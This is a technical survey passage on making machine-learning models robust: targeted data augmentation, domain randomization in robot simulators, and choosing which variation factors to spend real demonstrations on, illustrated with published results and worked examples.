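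The visible size of a change is a poor predictor of its effect on performance. Chen and colleagues also trained π0.5 to insert a battery into a computer mouse. At the strongest settings tested, it kept 95% of its normal performance when gravity changed but only 33% when the image was blurred. Changing the brightness altered the images about seven times as much as the blur did, but barely reduced performance. Developers therefore need experiments to rank the factors they have listed.

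### Four kinds of feature

Some factors are easy to classify. *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer* treats a visual change as safe if it leaves the reward and the dynamics unchanged. If a robot has to reach a red target, for example, training can vary the colour of the wall but not that of the target. Factors are harder to classify when one part of an image contains both a nuisance and a signal.

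Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, a different group from the robotics researchers cited earlier, address this problem. They call each source of data, such as one camera or one hospital, a domain. They then ask whether a feature depends on the label and whether it depends on the domain, which gives four kinds:

| Kind of feature | Depends on the label? | Depends on the domain? | Example in a wildlife photograph |
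|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Yes | No | The animal's shape and markings |
| Noise | No | No | The direction the animal faces |
| Robust, domain-dependent | Yes | Yes | Habitat, such as savanna or forest |
| Spurious, domain-dependent | No | Yes | Whether the background has two trees or three |

Generic augmentation, such as flipping the image, randomizes only the noise. Domain-invariant augmentation aims to randomize everything that depends on the domain, including habitat. Targeted augmentation randomizes the spurious features and preserves the robust ones. A developer who asks only what differs between sites will tend to choose domain-invariant augmentation and lose the signal that habitat provides.

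The answers in the table hold across all possible domains but may not hold in a small sample of them. If the only training camera that recorded elephants happens to face two trees, the trees predict elephants in the training data. Photographs of elephants from other cameras would remove this shortcut, but more photographs from the same camera would not.

### Moving animals to other backgrounds

The task in the iWildCam dataset is to name the animal species in photographs from fixed cameras, 243 of which supplied the training data. The background is nearly the same in every picture from one camera, so a model can learn to associate a particular clearing with a particular animal. Removing all information about the background would also hurt accuracy, because many of the animals are blurred, hidden or camouflaged, and in those pictures the habitat narrows down the possible species. For example,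 wild African elephants do not live in Guatemalan forests.

Gao and colleagues cut each animal out of its photograph and pasted it onto an empty scene from a training camera that had also recorded that species. This varies the trees and rocks but roughly preserves the habitat. For comparison, they also pasted animals onto empty scenes from any training camera.

They applied the same idea to two other datasets. In Camelyon17, a model looks for tumours in microscope images from several hospitals. The hospitals' tissue stains differ in colour, which is a nuisance. Their patients also differ in cancer stage, which affects the cells' appearance and is useful information. The targeted augmentation varies the stain colours without changing the cells' shapes. In BirdCalls, a model identifies birds from sound recordings. The augmentation moves each call onto a background recording from the same region,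 which keeps regional sounds such as insect calls. It also imitates changes in microphone settings.

The table gives results on cameras, hospitals and microphones that were absent from training. The metric is accuracy for Camelyon17, the hospital dataset, and macro F1 for the other two. Macro F1 is the average across species of a score that combines missed and false identifications.

| Dataset | No augmentation | Best generic augmentation | Any background | Targeted augmentation |
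|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 30.2 | 33.3 | 34.7 | 36.5 |
| Camelyon17 | 65.2 | 75.3 | Not applicable | 90.5 |
| BirdCalls | 27.8 | 31.8 | 33.7 | 37.8 |

On iWildCam, pasting animals onto any background gained 4.5 points, and restricting the choice of background gained another 1.8. Most of the benefit came from breaking the link between animals and individual backgrounds. On BirdCalls, preserving the regional sounds mattered more, adding 4.1 points. Testing on familiar microphones would not have revealed this, because the unrestricted version scored 76.0 on them and the targeted version scored 75.6.

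The rule for choosing backgrounds on iWildCam is a substitute for knowing the habitat. When Gao and colleagues instead used scenes from the same country, the score was almost the same, at 36.7. The rule doesn't help with rare species that only one camera has recorded, because all their new backgrounds come from that camera and the shortcut remains.

Pretraining reduces the benefit of targeted augmentation. With a large version of CLIP, the augmentation raised the iWildCam score from 43.5 to 45.5 and Camelyon17 accuracy from 96.0% to 97.1%.

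### How many training domains each method needs

Gao and colleagues also analysed a linear model in which each domain has *p* hidden attributes, of which *r* affect the label and the rest are spurious. Training uses *D* domains, with unlimited examples from each. A model that ignores every domain-dependent feature has a squared error that is *C* higher than the best possible model's.

With no augmentation or generic augmentation, the expected extra error in new domains is at least *C* × (1 − *D*/*p*) when *D* is smaller than *p*. With domain-invariant augmentation, it is exactly *C*, however many domains the developer adds. With targeted augmentation, once *D* is large enough relative to *r*, the extra error shrinks roughly in proportion to log(*D*)/*D* and no longer depends on the number of spurious attributes, because the model has stopped using them.

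The simulations used 5 robust attributes and 500 spurious ones, so *p* is 505. With 150 training domains, the formulas give an extra error of at least 0.70*C* without targeted augmentation and at most about 0.14*C* with it. Without targeted augmentation, a developer would need at least about 430 domains to bring the extra error down to 0.14*C*.

Domain-invariant augmentation looks worse in this theory than in the wildlife experiment, where pasting animals onto any background still helped. The theory assumes unlimited examples, which may explain part of the difference. In simulations with only 5,000 examples in total, domain-invariant augmentation beat no augmentation when there were few domains.

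The theory also assumes that new domains come from the same distribution as the training domains. A zoo camera would break this assumption, and habitat would then be a shortcut, because an elephant in a zoo might well stand in front of trees that don't grow in its natural habitat.

### Randomizing a signal

Colour is a common example of the opposite error, randomizing something the model needs. Many image models are first trained without labels to produce similar features for two altered copies of the same photograph. The alterations usually include random hue changes and conversion to grey, which encourage the model to ignore colour. *Feature Dropout* (2022) points out that these alterations are standard even though identifying bird species requires colour.

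In *Planckian Jitter*, Zini, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of the usual colour changes on images 32 pixels wide. The changes raised accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of everyday objects and animals, from 41.9% to 59.9%, but lowered it on a set of flower species from 36.5% to 30.0%.

Their solution treats the colour of the light and the colour of the object as separate factors. It recolours each photograph as if the light source had changed, within a range from warm lamplight to bluish daylight. Accuracy on the flowers rose to 42.8%, but accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 47.3%, well below the result with the usual changes. On larger images, the method was better than the usual changes at identifying bird species (56.3% against 54.5%) but, unlike before, worse at identifying flowers (90.3% against 93.2%). Zini and colleagues suspect that larger images show enough shape and texture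 to identify a flower without much help from colour. If so, the value of colour as a signal depends on what other information the image contains.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, ran a similar test with rotation. A simple classifier using a model's learned features identified which of four orientations an image was in with 61.1% accuracy. After they added random rotation to the model's training, this fell to 43.3%, and accuracy at recognising objects fell from 81.0% to 79.4%. They then trained a model with several sets of features, each still sensitive to one kind of alteration. It scored 65.2% on rotation and 80.2% on objects. This approach lets developers postpone the choice between nuisance and signal until they have labelled examples of the final task.

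A factor may also be harmless for some classes and informative for others. *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) reports that standard random cropping raised average accuracy on flower species by 2% but made some species harder to recognise. Developers who check only average accuracy will miss such losses.

### What causal reasoning requires

Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2020) use causal models to determine when randomizing a factor is justified (*Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*). Suppose photographs show cows on green pasture and camels in deserts. The country where each photograph was taken influences both the animal and the landscape, so the landscape predicts the animal. Moving cows to the desert would break this link. Such a move is an intervention, a change imposed from outside on one part of the process that produces the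 data.

Augmentation can imitate this intervention without anyone having to photograph cows in new places. We can write a photograph as *f*(*s*, *a*), where *s* stands for the scenery's features and *a* for the animal's. The augmentation is valid if altering the finished photograph gives the same result as changing the scenery before taking it: aug(*f*(*s*, *a*)) = *f*(*s*′, *a*). Changing the hue of the whole photograph fails this condition if the animal's colour helps to identify it, because the change also affects *a*.

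To use this condition, developers must know which features the domain causes and have an operation that changes all of those features and nothing else. Ilse and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually cannot check this, but argue that an imperfect augmentation may still help if it weakens the shortcut more than it damages the signal.

*Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer* proves that, in a linear setting, training can identify all the direct causes of the reward if it includes an intervention on every variable. A developer with an incomplete list cannot meet this even stricter condition.

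Ilse and colleagues also propose a way to choose augmentations from a list, one of several methods that infer nuisances from data. They train a classifier to guess which domain an altered image came from, then select the alteration that makes the domain hardest to guess. On wildlife photographs, this test would favour alterations that erase the habitat, because habitat helps to identify the camera. Ilse and colleagues disagree with Gao and colleagues because they assume that the link between domain and label may break, while Gao and colleagues assume that new cameras will resemble the old ones on average. Nobody can tell from the training photographs which assumption is right, because that depends on where people put the next cameras.

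### Targeted augmentation with less expert knowledge

Cutting out animals requires a mask for each one, and varying tissue stains requires knowledge of the stains. *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method intended to need neither. It splits an image into waves of different frequencies. The strength of the waves (amplitude) mostly carries colour and general appearance, while their alignment (phase) carries much of the layout and shape. The method blends the amplitudes of two images from different domains and keeps the phase of the first. It also blends the two images pixel by pixel, then mixes the two results.

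The method scored 36.3 on iWildCam, 96.3% on Camelyon17 and 38.3 on BirdCalls, compared with 36.5, 90.5% and 37.8 for Gao and colleagues' augmentations. The Camelyon17 comparison is misleading because Wang and colleagues started from a pretrained network that already reached 91.4% without the blending. Blending only the pixels cut accuracy to 69.8%, presumably because it obscured the cells' shapes. Blending only the amplitudes raised accuracy from 91.4% to 95.3%.

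The method replaces knowledge of each dataset with a general assumption that amplitude contains mostly nuisances and phase mostly signals. Developers still have to tune how strongly to blend. Wang and colleagues also assume access to unlabelled data from the deployment setting. On a fourth dataset, of galaxies, accuracy on images from a new telescope rose from 49.5% to 62.3%. All the training images came from a single telescope, so blending them with each other would not have varied the telescope. The method therefore blended in unlabelled test images from the new one.

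## Randomizing a simulator: which parameters and how widely

In a physics simulator, developers can randomize signals as well as nuisances, because the simulator recalculates the result of each action. They still have to decide which parameters to randomize and how wide to make each range.

### The objective and its assumption

Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019), in *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*, express the aim of domain randomization as a formula. Let *m* be one complete setting of the simulator, with a particular friction, mass, gravity and so on, and let *J*(θ, *m*) be the total reward that a policy with weights θ earns on average in that setting. The developer chooses a distribution *p*(φ), where φ is a list of numbers such as the two ends of each range. Training then looks for

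θ(φ) = argmax over θ of E[*J*(θ, *m*)], with *m* drawn from *p*(φ).

The formula maximizes the policy's average reward across the random settings. The developer wants a high reward in the setting *r* that matches the real world, but *r* does not appear in the formula. The usual justification is that *r* lies in the support of *p*(φ), so training includes situations like the real one. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) gives this reason for using a broad distribution with language models that call software tools. It varies text noise, temporary tool failures and irrelevant extra tools instead of friction and sensor noise.

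Widening parameter ranges cannot make up for an important effect that the simulator's equations leave out. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes this problem in an older OpenAI simulator, where the last two joints of each finger always turned by about the same amount. On the real hand, one joint bends before the other, and varying friction or mass would not have reproduced that sequence. The team added a simulated tendon and pulleys to each finger, recalibrated the model against recordings of the real hand, and found that performance improved significantly. They also modeled motor delay and slack, which the physics engine lacked, and added random disturbances to cover effects that were still missing.

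### The cost of wide ranges

If a developer who is unsure of the real values makes every range much wider, very few training episodes may come from the region the old ranges covered. Suppose the simulator has ten random parameters and the developer doubles the width of each range around its old interval. Each parameter then has a 1 in 2 chance of falling inside its old interval, so all ten do so in only 1 draw in 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Widening each range by just 10% leaves 39% of draws in the old region. With 95 parameters, the number that Peng and colleagues randomized for their puck-pushing arm, doubling every range would leave about 1 draw in 4 × 10²⁸ there.

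In practice, the loss is usually smaller than these figures suggest, because a policy also learns from settings just outside the old region and some parameters hardly affect the task. Dilution matters most when many parameters each change what the policy has to do.

Wide ranges can also produce cautious policies. Suppose the warehouse robot earns a reward equal to its carrying speed in metres per second, but gets −1 instead if it drops the box. Each box has a highest safe speed, which depends on its friction, and the robot has to pick one speed for all boxes. If training draws the safe speed uniformly between 0.9 and 1.1, the best choice is 0.9, which never drops a box. If training draws it uniformly between 0.2 and 1.8, the best choice is 0.4, because a faster robot would lose more from dropped boxes than it gained in speed. Both ranges are centred on 1.0, but in a warehouse where the safe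 speed is 1.0, the robot trained on the wide range carries boxes less than half as fast as the other. It could do better if it noticed small slips and adjusted its speed, which requires a policy with memory.

Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, compared randomizing parameters over a wide range with measuring them. They trained policies to control a pendulum whose mass and length were unknown, and used a second simulator as the "real" system. Scores were negative, and those closer to zero were better. Policies trained around the engineers' initial guess scored −771. Drawing both parameters from 0.3 to 3.0, a range that included the true values of 2.0 and 1.5, gave −749, a difference small enough to be chance. Estimating the parameters from ten trial runs on the target, then training on that estimate alone, gave −344. Adding random variation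 around the estimate never helped, and variation of 50% lowered the score by 165 to 198 points.

The test favoured measurement because some setting of the training simulator matched the target exactly and only two parameters were unknown. Rizvi and Tomar expect wide ranges to be more useful when the simulator leaves something out. They note that policies trained on wide ranges may have needed more training time. When they moved the true values further from the initial guess, random variation did help policies that had no measurements.

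In *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies*, Xu and Tran (2026) found that small ranges worked best on a real motorized cart that swings a pendulum upright. They calculated how strongly each parameter affected the simulated motion, then varied three motor parameters with low to moderate influence by up to 5%. Only the resulting controller worked in the laboratory. Controllers trained with four parameters varied by 10%, all parameters varied by 10%, or no variation failed. The number of parameters and the size of the ranges changed together, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered.

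### When theory guarantees transfer

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* proves, under strong assumptions, that a policy trained only in simulation can do well in the real world. The paper assumes that one setting of the simulator matches reality exactly and that training finds the policy with the best average performance across settings. The policy must remember everything that has happened in the episode, and it must be possible to get from any state to any other within *D* steps on average.

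The paper defines the sim-to-real gap, over a task of *H* steps, as the return of the best real-world policy minus that of the trained policy. In the worst case, the gap grows in proportion to *H*. But if the simulator has *M* possible settings, the gap is at most of the order of *D* × √(*M*³*H* log(*MH*)). Ignoring the logarithm, a task 100 times longer has a bound only 10 times larger, so the bound on the average loss per step falls to a tenth. The policy can use its early steps to identify its setting and then act accordingly. If every pair of settings differs clearly in the effect of at least one action, the bound grows even more slowly, as a power of log *H*.

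For continuous ranges, the bound is *A*/*q* + *L*ε, where *q* is the probability that a random draw lands within a distance ε of the real setting, *L* measures how quickly the return changes with the parameters near that setting, and *A* grows roughly with the square root of *H*. Dilution lowers *q*. If the real setting and its neighbourhood lie inside the original ranges, doubling the width of ten of them divides *q* by 1,024 and makes the first term at least 1,024 times larger. The actual loss may be far smaller, since the bound is only an upper limit.

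The assumption about moving between states excludes permanent mistakes, such as a robot dropping a box where its arm can't reach. Without this assumption, the gap can grow in proportion to *H*. Xu and Tran add that the known bounds require a finite set of actions, whereas a motor's voltage can take any value in a range.

### Setting ranges by hand or by trial on the target

The most common approach is to draw each parameter uniformly from a fixed range, according to Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) in *DrEureka*. The developer chooses the parameters and their ranges, and training does not change them. *Scaffolding Dexterous Manipulation with Vision-Language Models* (2025), for example, multiplies the stiffness and damping of a robot's joints by random factors between 0.3 and 3.0. The method needs no real data, but developers often revise the ranges after a failed test on the robot. Mehta,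 Diaz and colleagues (2019) point out in *Active Domain Randomization* that such a failure reveals little about its cause, so the revisions are largely trial and error.

Vuong and colleagues replaced this manual revision with a search for the φ that maximizes *J*(θ(φ), *r*), the trained policy's reward in the target. They used the cross-entropy method, which tries a batch of distributions, keeps the highest-scoring ones and picks the next batch near them. Scoring a distribution requires training a policy on it and then running that policy in the target.

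The tests of the method used two simulators, with one standing in for reality. The search adjusted the mean and variance of 9 parameters for a one-legged hopping robot and 15 for a two-legged walker. Averaged over five runs, performance in the target simulator rose by 102% for the hopper and 80% for the walker, compared with the starting distribution. That distribution gave every parameter a variance of 1, regardless of its scale, so some of the gain may come from replacing a poor default. On a real robot, every score would also require physical trials, and the robot would fall in some of them.

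### Searching for difficult settings inside fixed ranges

Active Domain Randomization (Mehta et al.) samples from the developer's ranges, but not uniformly. It also needs a reference setting, usually the simulator's defaults, but no data from the target.

A learned sampler proposes settings within the ranges. The current policy runs in each proposed setting and in the reference setting, and a classifier called the discriminator learns to tell from the recorded behaviour which setting each episode came from. The sampler gets more reward when the discriminator correctly identifies the proposed setting, so it learns to propose settings where the policy behaves differently from how it behaves in the reference setting. The policy trains on these proposals. As it masters a setting, its behaviour there becomes more like its behaviour in the reference setting, and the sampler starts proposing other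 settings. Different behaviour doesn't always mean that a setting is difficult, since even a good policy may have to push a slippery puck differently from a rough one.

In a simulated moon landing, Mehta and colleagues varied engine strength from 8 to 20. Uniform sampling produced policies that failed with weak engines, which make landing harder, while the learned sampler did almost as well as training on a hand-picked range of 8 to 11. They also tested two tasks on real robot arms, with 125 trials for each method and condition. The learned sampler's average performance was similar to or better than that of uniform sampling, and its results were more consistent.

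The method still depends on sensible ranges. In an earlier experiment, the range for engine strength went down to 6, although landing is almost impossible below about 8. The sampler concentrated on these very low values, and the resulting policies were useless. Selecting by regret avoids this in principle, because regret is low where even the best policy fails. The researchers could at least see from the skewed sampling which range was wrong before they tried anything on a robot.

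### Widening ranges as the policy improves

OpenAI's automatic domain randomization starts with no variation. For the hand's control policy, each parameter begins at a value calibrated on the real robot. The algorithm regularly sets one parameter to the upper or lower end of its current range, draws the others at random, and records how well the policy does. Once it has enough results for that end, it averages them. It moves the end outwards by a fixed step if the average is above a high threshold, and back if the average is below a low one. Throughout, the policy trains on values drawn from the current ranges. The developer supplies the list of parameters, the thresholds and the step size. After calibration, the algorithm needs no real data.

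Akkaya and colleagues measured the effect on a simpler task, turning a block in the hand to a series of target positions. They tested each policy in ten trials on the real hand, with each trial capped at 50 successes in a row.

| Policy | Training time | Average successes in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand | 13.8 days | 2.7 |
| Automatic widening, early | 0.6 days | 1.4 |
| Automatic widening, later | 4.4 days | 3.2 |
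| Automatic widening, later still | 13.8 days | 13.3 |
| Automatic widening, longest run at larger scale | Not stated | 32.0 |

The two policies with 13.8 days of training used the same network and training settings, so the difference between them comes from the ranges. The policy with hand-set ranges scored slightly higher in simulation, 42.5 against 40.5. Those ranges came from an earlier project, in which a policy averaged 18.8 successes on the robot. The team had since changed the robot and the simulator without retuning the ranges.

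The typical range was about 2.7 times as wide for the 13.8-day policy as for the 0.6-day policy. Dilution did less harm here because the policy had already mastered the narrower ranges. In another simulation test, policies trained from scratch on fixed ranges learned more slowly when the ranges were wider. Even so, widening takes a great deal of computing. The Rubik's Cube policy trained on about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

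The algorithm tests one end of one parameter's range at a time and draws the other parameters at random. It therefore rarely tests settings where several parameters are extreme at once, so a policy could pass every test and still fail in those settings.

Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, widen all the parameters together. Their method, DORAEMON, looks for the distribution with the highest entropy, a measure of how spread out it is, subject to a minimum success rate:

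maximize *H*(*p*) subject to P(success) ≥ α.

The developer has to define success, such as getting a box within 3 centimetres of a target, and choose a minimum success rate, α, which was 0.5 in the experiments. The algorithm uses no real data. After each batch of training episodes, it estimates the policy's success rate under slightly different distributions by reweighting the results it already has. For example, an episode counts double if its setting is twice as likely under the new distribution. The algorithm then moves to the most spread-out nearby distribution where the estimated success rate is still at least α. If success has fallen below α, the algorithm moves back towards settings where the policy does better.

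Their real test was a robot arm pushing a box with an unknown centre of mass. The simulator had 17 random parameters, and each method made 30 real attempts:

| Method | Successful pushes out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No randomization | 4 |
| Fixed wide ranges | 0 |
| OpenAI's automatic widening | 8 |
| LSDR, which adapts the distribution to do well across a reference range | 14 |
| DORAEMON | 18 |

None of the ten policies trained on the fixed wide ranges learned to push the box usefully, so here excessive variation was worse than none. DORAEMON beat LSDR by only four pushes, which could be chance. OpenAI's method may also have done worse because it had less computing power than it was designed for. Tiboni and colleagues attribute its poor performance to inefficient use of data, because each result can adjust only one end of one range.

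The minimum success rate applies to the training distribution as a whole. With α at 0.5, a policy may fail in half of its training settings, and the real setting may be among them.

Developers now use gradual widening routinely. The robot simulator *Isaac Lab* (2025) includes OpenAI's method as an option. *Multimodal Fusion for Sim2real Transfer in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that large ranges can make training diverge, and widens them only once the policy's success rate is high enough. *ADEPT* (2026) widens the ranges as the success rate rises, until object mass varies from 0.5 to 3 times its normal value. Its developers chose those final limits in advance, so success determines only how quickly training reaches them.

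### Who names the parameters

All these algorithms adjust a distribution over parameters that people chose beforehand. If the simulator's table is always 75 centimetres high and nobody has listed table height as a parameter, OpenAI's method and DORAEMON will keep widening the ranges of friction, mass and lighting without ever changing the table's height. The method of Vuong and colleagues would at least measure a low score at the second warehouse, but its search could only change the listed parameters. It might settle on an odd friction value that partly compensates for the wrong table height.

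Language models can help choose which parameters to randomize and how widely. In *DrEureka*, a language model writes a reward function, which is used to train an initial policy. The system then changes one physical parameter at a time and records the lowest and highest values at which the policy still succeeds. The language model receives the full list of adjustable parameters with these limits, chooses which parameters to randomize, and sets a range for each. Ma and colleagues report that this worked better than using the limits as the ranges, which could be too wide for the policy to learn well.

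On a real four-legged robot, the resulting policies walked 34% faster than policies from a human-designed setup. On a robot hand, the best policy rotated a cube almost four times as often as the human-designed one. These gains reflect the new reward functions as well as the new ranges. The system also produces several sets of ranges and cannot rank them in simulation, because each policy trains on a different distribution, so finding the best set takes trials on the robot.

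*DexSim2Real* (Zeng et al., 2026) uses a vision-language model to judge how closely simulated images resemble real photographs. Its algorithm sets ranges for parameters including lighting, camera position, friction and mass. It favours settings that look realistic, with an added reward for keeping the distribution spread out. The method needs real photographs but no robot trials. Photographs show lighting well but give little information about friction or mass, so the realism score is probably a weaker guide to those ranges.

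Both systems choose from parameters that the simulator already has. The model in *DrEureka* might select table height as a factor to vary when the developers had overlooked it, but only if the simulator's code made the height adjustable.

*EmbodiedSmith* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) goes further by having AI agents create simulated objects, arrange rooms and devise tasks. A model assigns physical parameters to each object, and simulated tests check that the object rests, collides and responds to pushes plausibly. Such a system could produce tables of many heights even if nobody asked for them. It can also add soft objects and liquids, which many simulators leave out. The physics engine still limits what training can vary. In the version Qin and colleagues evaluated, soft objects did not fully regain their shape after the robot let go, and the system recorded this flaw but accepted the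 objects anyway.

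## Measuring which factors deserve a limited data budget

Real demonstrations cost far more than simulated ones, so developers who train robots to imitate recorded demonstrations have to limit how much variation they collect. If the warehouse team can afford 60 more demonstrations, it could use them to vary table height, camera angle or lighting, split them equally among the three, or first run experiments to find out which factor is most worth varying.

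### Factored scaling curves

Zha, Badithela and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves*, describe a way to predict what more data on each factor would achieve. They start with a dataset in which each demonstration varies at most one factor and leaves the rest at their normal values. For each factor, the developer then takes these steps:

1. Remove every demonstration that varies the factor, and train a policy on what remains.
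2. Put the removed demonstrations back in portions, such as a third at a time, and train a new policy at each size.
3. Test all these policies in the same conditions, which vary every factor and use values absent from training.
4. Fit a curve to the success rates. Four dataset sizes are often enough.
5. Extend the curve to predict the success rate after *K* more demonstrations of that factor.

The curve is a power law. If the dataset contains *n* demonstrations of the factor and *m* others, the predicted success rate is

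Φ(*n*) = 1 − *a*(*n* + *m*)^*b*,

where the fit chooses a positive *a* and a negative *b*. The predicted gain per demonstration is (Φ(*n* + *K*) − Φ(*n*)) / *K*, with *n* now the number already in the dataset. The developer can spend the whole budget on the factor with the largest gain or divide it among the factors in proportion to their gains. Nobody has to record anything new until this choice is made.

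Suppose the warehouse team has 120 demonstrations, 40 each for table height, camera angle and glare. A policy trained on all of them succeeds in 60% of test trials. Without the table-height demonstrations, success is 45%. Increasing the dataset from 80 to 120 therefore cuts the failure rate from 55% to 40%. Under a power law, multiplying the size of the dataset by 1.5 always multiplies the failure rate by the same number. Another 60 demonstrations would take the total from 120 to 180, which is again 1.5 times as many, so the failure rate should fall to 40% × 40/55, or about 29%. The same calculation for each factor gives:

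| Factor | Success without its demonstrations | Predicted success with 60 more | Predicted gain | Share of 60 if divided by gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table height | 45% | 70.9% | 10.9 points | 29 |
| Camera angle | 50% | 68.0% | 8.0 points | 21 |
| Glare | 56% | 63.6% | 3.6 points | 10 |

All three curves pass through 60% at the current dataset, because they share the policy trained on everything. The factors differ only in how steeply success is still rising. (The example uses two points per curve to keep the arithmetic short.)

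### How well the curves guide spending

Zha and colleagues studied eight factors. Five were visual: table texture, lighting, camera pose, distracting objects and background. The other three were table height, object position and the robot's starting pose. They used five simulated tasks and ran 3,000 or more trials for each policy. To reduce training, they usually paired the factors and drew one curve per pair, which took 12 policies for the five visual factors. They then used the whole budget on the best pair.

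The table shows success rates after 100 added demonstrations. The last column shows the rates when a developer gives the whole budget to the factor with the lowest success rate.

| Simulated task | Scaling curves | Equal split | Weakest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 64.4% | 64.3% | 65.9% |
| Peg insertion, visual factors | 45.3% | 28.1% | 28.1% |
| Peg insertion, all eight factors | 57.9% | 49.5% | 52.7% |
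| Pulling a cube with a tool, visual factors | 83.5% | 56.6% | 83.1% |
| Pulling a cube with a tool, all eight factors | 83.4% | 78.5% | 62.5% |
| Average | 66.9% | 55.4% | 58.5% |

The curves gave no advantage on pick and place, where the factors mattered about equally. Dividing the budget in proportion to the predicted gains worked better there and reached 70.2%.

On real robots, the researchers trained one policy from scratch to pick and place a toy tomato. They also fine-tuned π0, a pretrained robot-control model, to fold a towel and to put a computer mouse in a drawer. Using the curves raised success by up to 26% over the best competing method. Each policy was tested in only about 15 to 20 trials, so that difference amounts to a handful of trials.

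The advantage of dividing the budget according to predicted gain shrinks when there is already plenty of data. For peg insertion with all eight factors, Zha and colleagues doubled the starting dataset to 480 demonstrations. After 100 more demonstrations, dividing by predicted gain gave 72.4% and an equal split gave 56.0%. After 500 more, the equal split did better, with 63.0% against 59.4%. Zha and colleagues suspect that performance had levelled off and that noise in the tests also affected the result. For large budgets, they suggest collecting some of the data, testing again and then choosing the next factor.

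*Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems* (Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) sorts driving clips into groups, for example by city, and models how the benefit of adding clips from each group levels off. The gain from *n* clips of one group is *a*(1 − *e*^(−*n*/τ)), where *a* is the maximum gain from that group and τ sets how quickly the gain levels off. The algorithm picks one clip at a time from the group with the largest predicted next gain, so it moves to another city once more clips from the first would add little. It matched the driving score from the full dataset with 42% fewer clips.

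### Why the weakest factor can be a poor purchase

A low score shows that a policy does badly under some condition, but not how quickly more demonstrations would help. In the warehouse example, suppose the policy succeeds in 55% of trials at new table heights, 75% at new camera angles and 50% under new glare, which averages to the 60% above. Glare has the lowest score but also the smallest predicted gain, perhaps because it hides the edge of the box and more demonstrations can't make the edge visible. Camera angle has the highest score, yet its predicted gain is more than twice that of glare. Demonstrations of one factor can also improve performance under the others, and a curve includes this benefit because it tracks overall success.

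*Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (Liao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem at the level of individual settings. The team mapped the performance of fine-tuned π0 policies in 2,331 real trials on three tasks, varying object position, table height and camera viewpoint. The settings with the worst scores were not the best places to add demonstrations, and performance at some settings fell despite the extra data. They point out that scores alone cannot distinguish a setting that needs many demonstrations from one where demonstrations have little influence.

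Mapping performance itself takes many trials, and the paper's main result is a method that needs fewer. After 30 random trials, a statistical model predicts the score at every untested setting, and the method picks the next trial that is likely to be most informative. With a budget of 100 trials, this typically took 20 to 40 fewer trials than random testing to reach the same accuracy.

The same question arises for the words in an instruction. In *Scale Up Strategically*, Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies on data in which, for example, each colour always appeared with one type of object. They then asked for a blue cup when the scene held only a blue star and a red cup. A robot that reached for the star was relying on colour, and one that reached for the cup was relying on object type. Across six models, colour was generally the strongest cue, while most models neglected verbs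 and sizes.

Qi and colleagues then kept the number of demonstrations fixed but gave more of them to the neglected factors. When all five types of word varied, 400 demonstrations chosen this way did better than 800 chosen by other strategies. When only verbs and sizes varied, though, π0.5 reached 51% with their method and 68% with randomly chosen combinations. They attribute this to size being hard to judge from relative geometry, which makes extra size demonstrations less reliable. Measuring neglect was therefore a good way to find what the policies lacked, but it predicted less reliably what more data could fix.

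### Predicting failures from edited photographs

Scaling curves require many trained policies and many trials. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma et al., 2025) describes RoboART, a system meant to find a policy's weak factors without running the robot in the changed conditions. An image generator edits photographs from ordinary episodes to show, for example, blue light or a person beside the table. A vision-language model then discards edits that don't match the request.

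RoboART then measures how far each edited image lies from familiar ones in the policy's internal representation, and flags those beyond a threshold. Developers more often use this kind of anomaly detection to catch unfamiliar situations during deployment. RoboART sets the threshold using the policy's known success rate, so if the policy succeeds in 65% of ordinary trials, it flags about 35% of ordinary images. If it flags 90% of the images edited to show a different table height, it predicts 10% success at that height.

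The researchers checked the predictions for two policies in more than 500 real trials. They tested twelve changes: three colours of light, three table colours, four distracting objects, a nearby person and a new table height. The predicted success rates were off by 0.10 on average for one policy and 0.19 for the other. The rank correlations between predicted and actual success rates were 0.8 and 0.7, where 1 would be a perfect match. Some of the error may come from the measured success rates, which are uncertain with about 20 trials per condition.

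The results were hard to guess in advance. The first policy, trained on more than 3,000 demonstrations with varied objects and positions, succeeded about 65% of the time in ordinary conditions. A person standing near the table made little difference, but a new table height cut success to about 10%.

Majumdar and colleagues then recorded about 100 demonstrations in each of the three conditions where they had predicted the worst performance: blue light, the new table height and a blue table. After they trained the policy further on a mix of old and new data, its success rate in those conditions rose to 2 to 7 times its earlier level. Under the other colours of light and table, for which they had recorded no new data, it rose to 2 to 5 times its earlier level. Because these comparisons are with the original policy, they don't show how much of the gain came from choosing the right conditions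 and how much from having about 300 more demonstrations.

Zha and colleagues also drew their curves using a similar measure of distance instead of robot trials. On three simulated tasks with 100 added demonstrations, this version averaged about 67% success, compared with 69% for curves based on actual success rates. It still needs photographs from the target conditions.

#### Rankings that do not carry over

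Published rankings of factors disagree, so a developer may not be able to reuse one. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, reports that current general-purpose policies withstood large changes in lighting and lost less than 5% with new table textures, but depended heavily on the position of the wrist camera. Yet when Zha and colleagues fine-tuned π0 to put a mouse in a drawer, lighting and table texture were the most valuable pair of factors to add data for.

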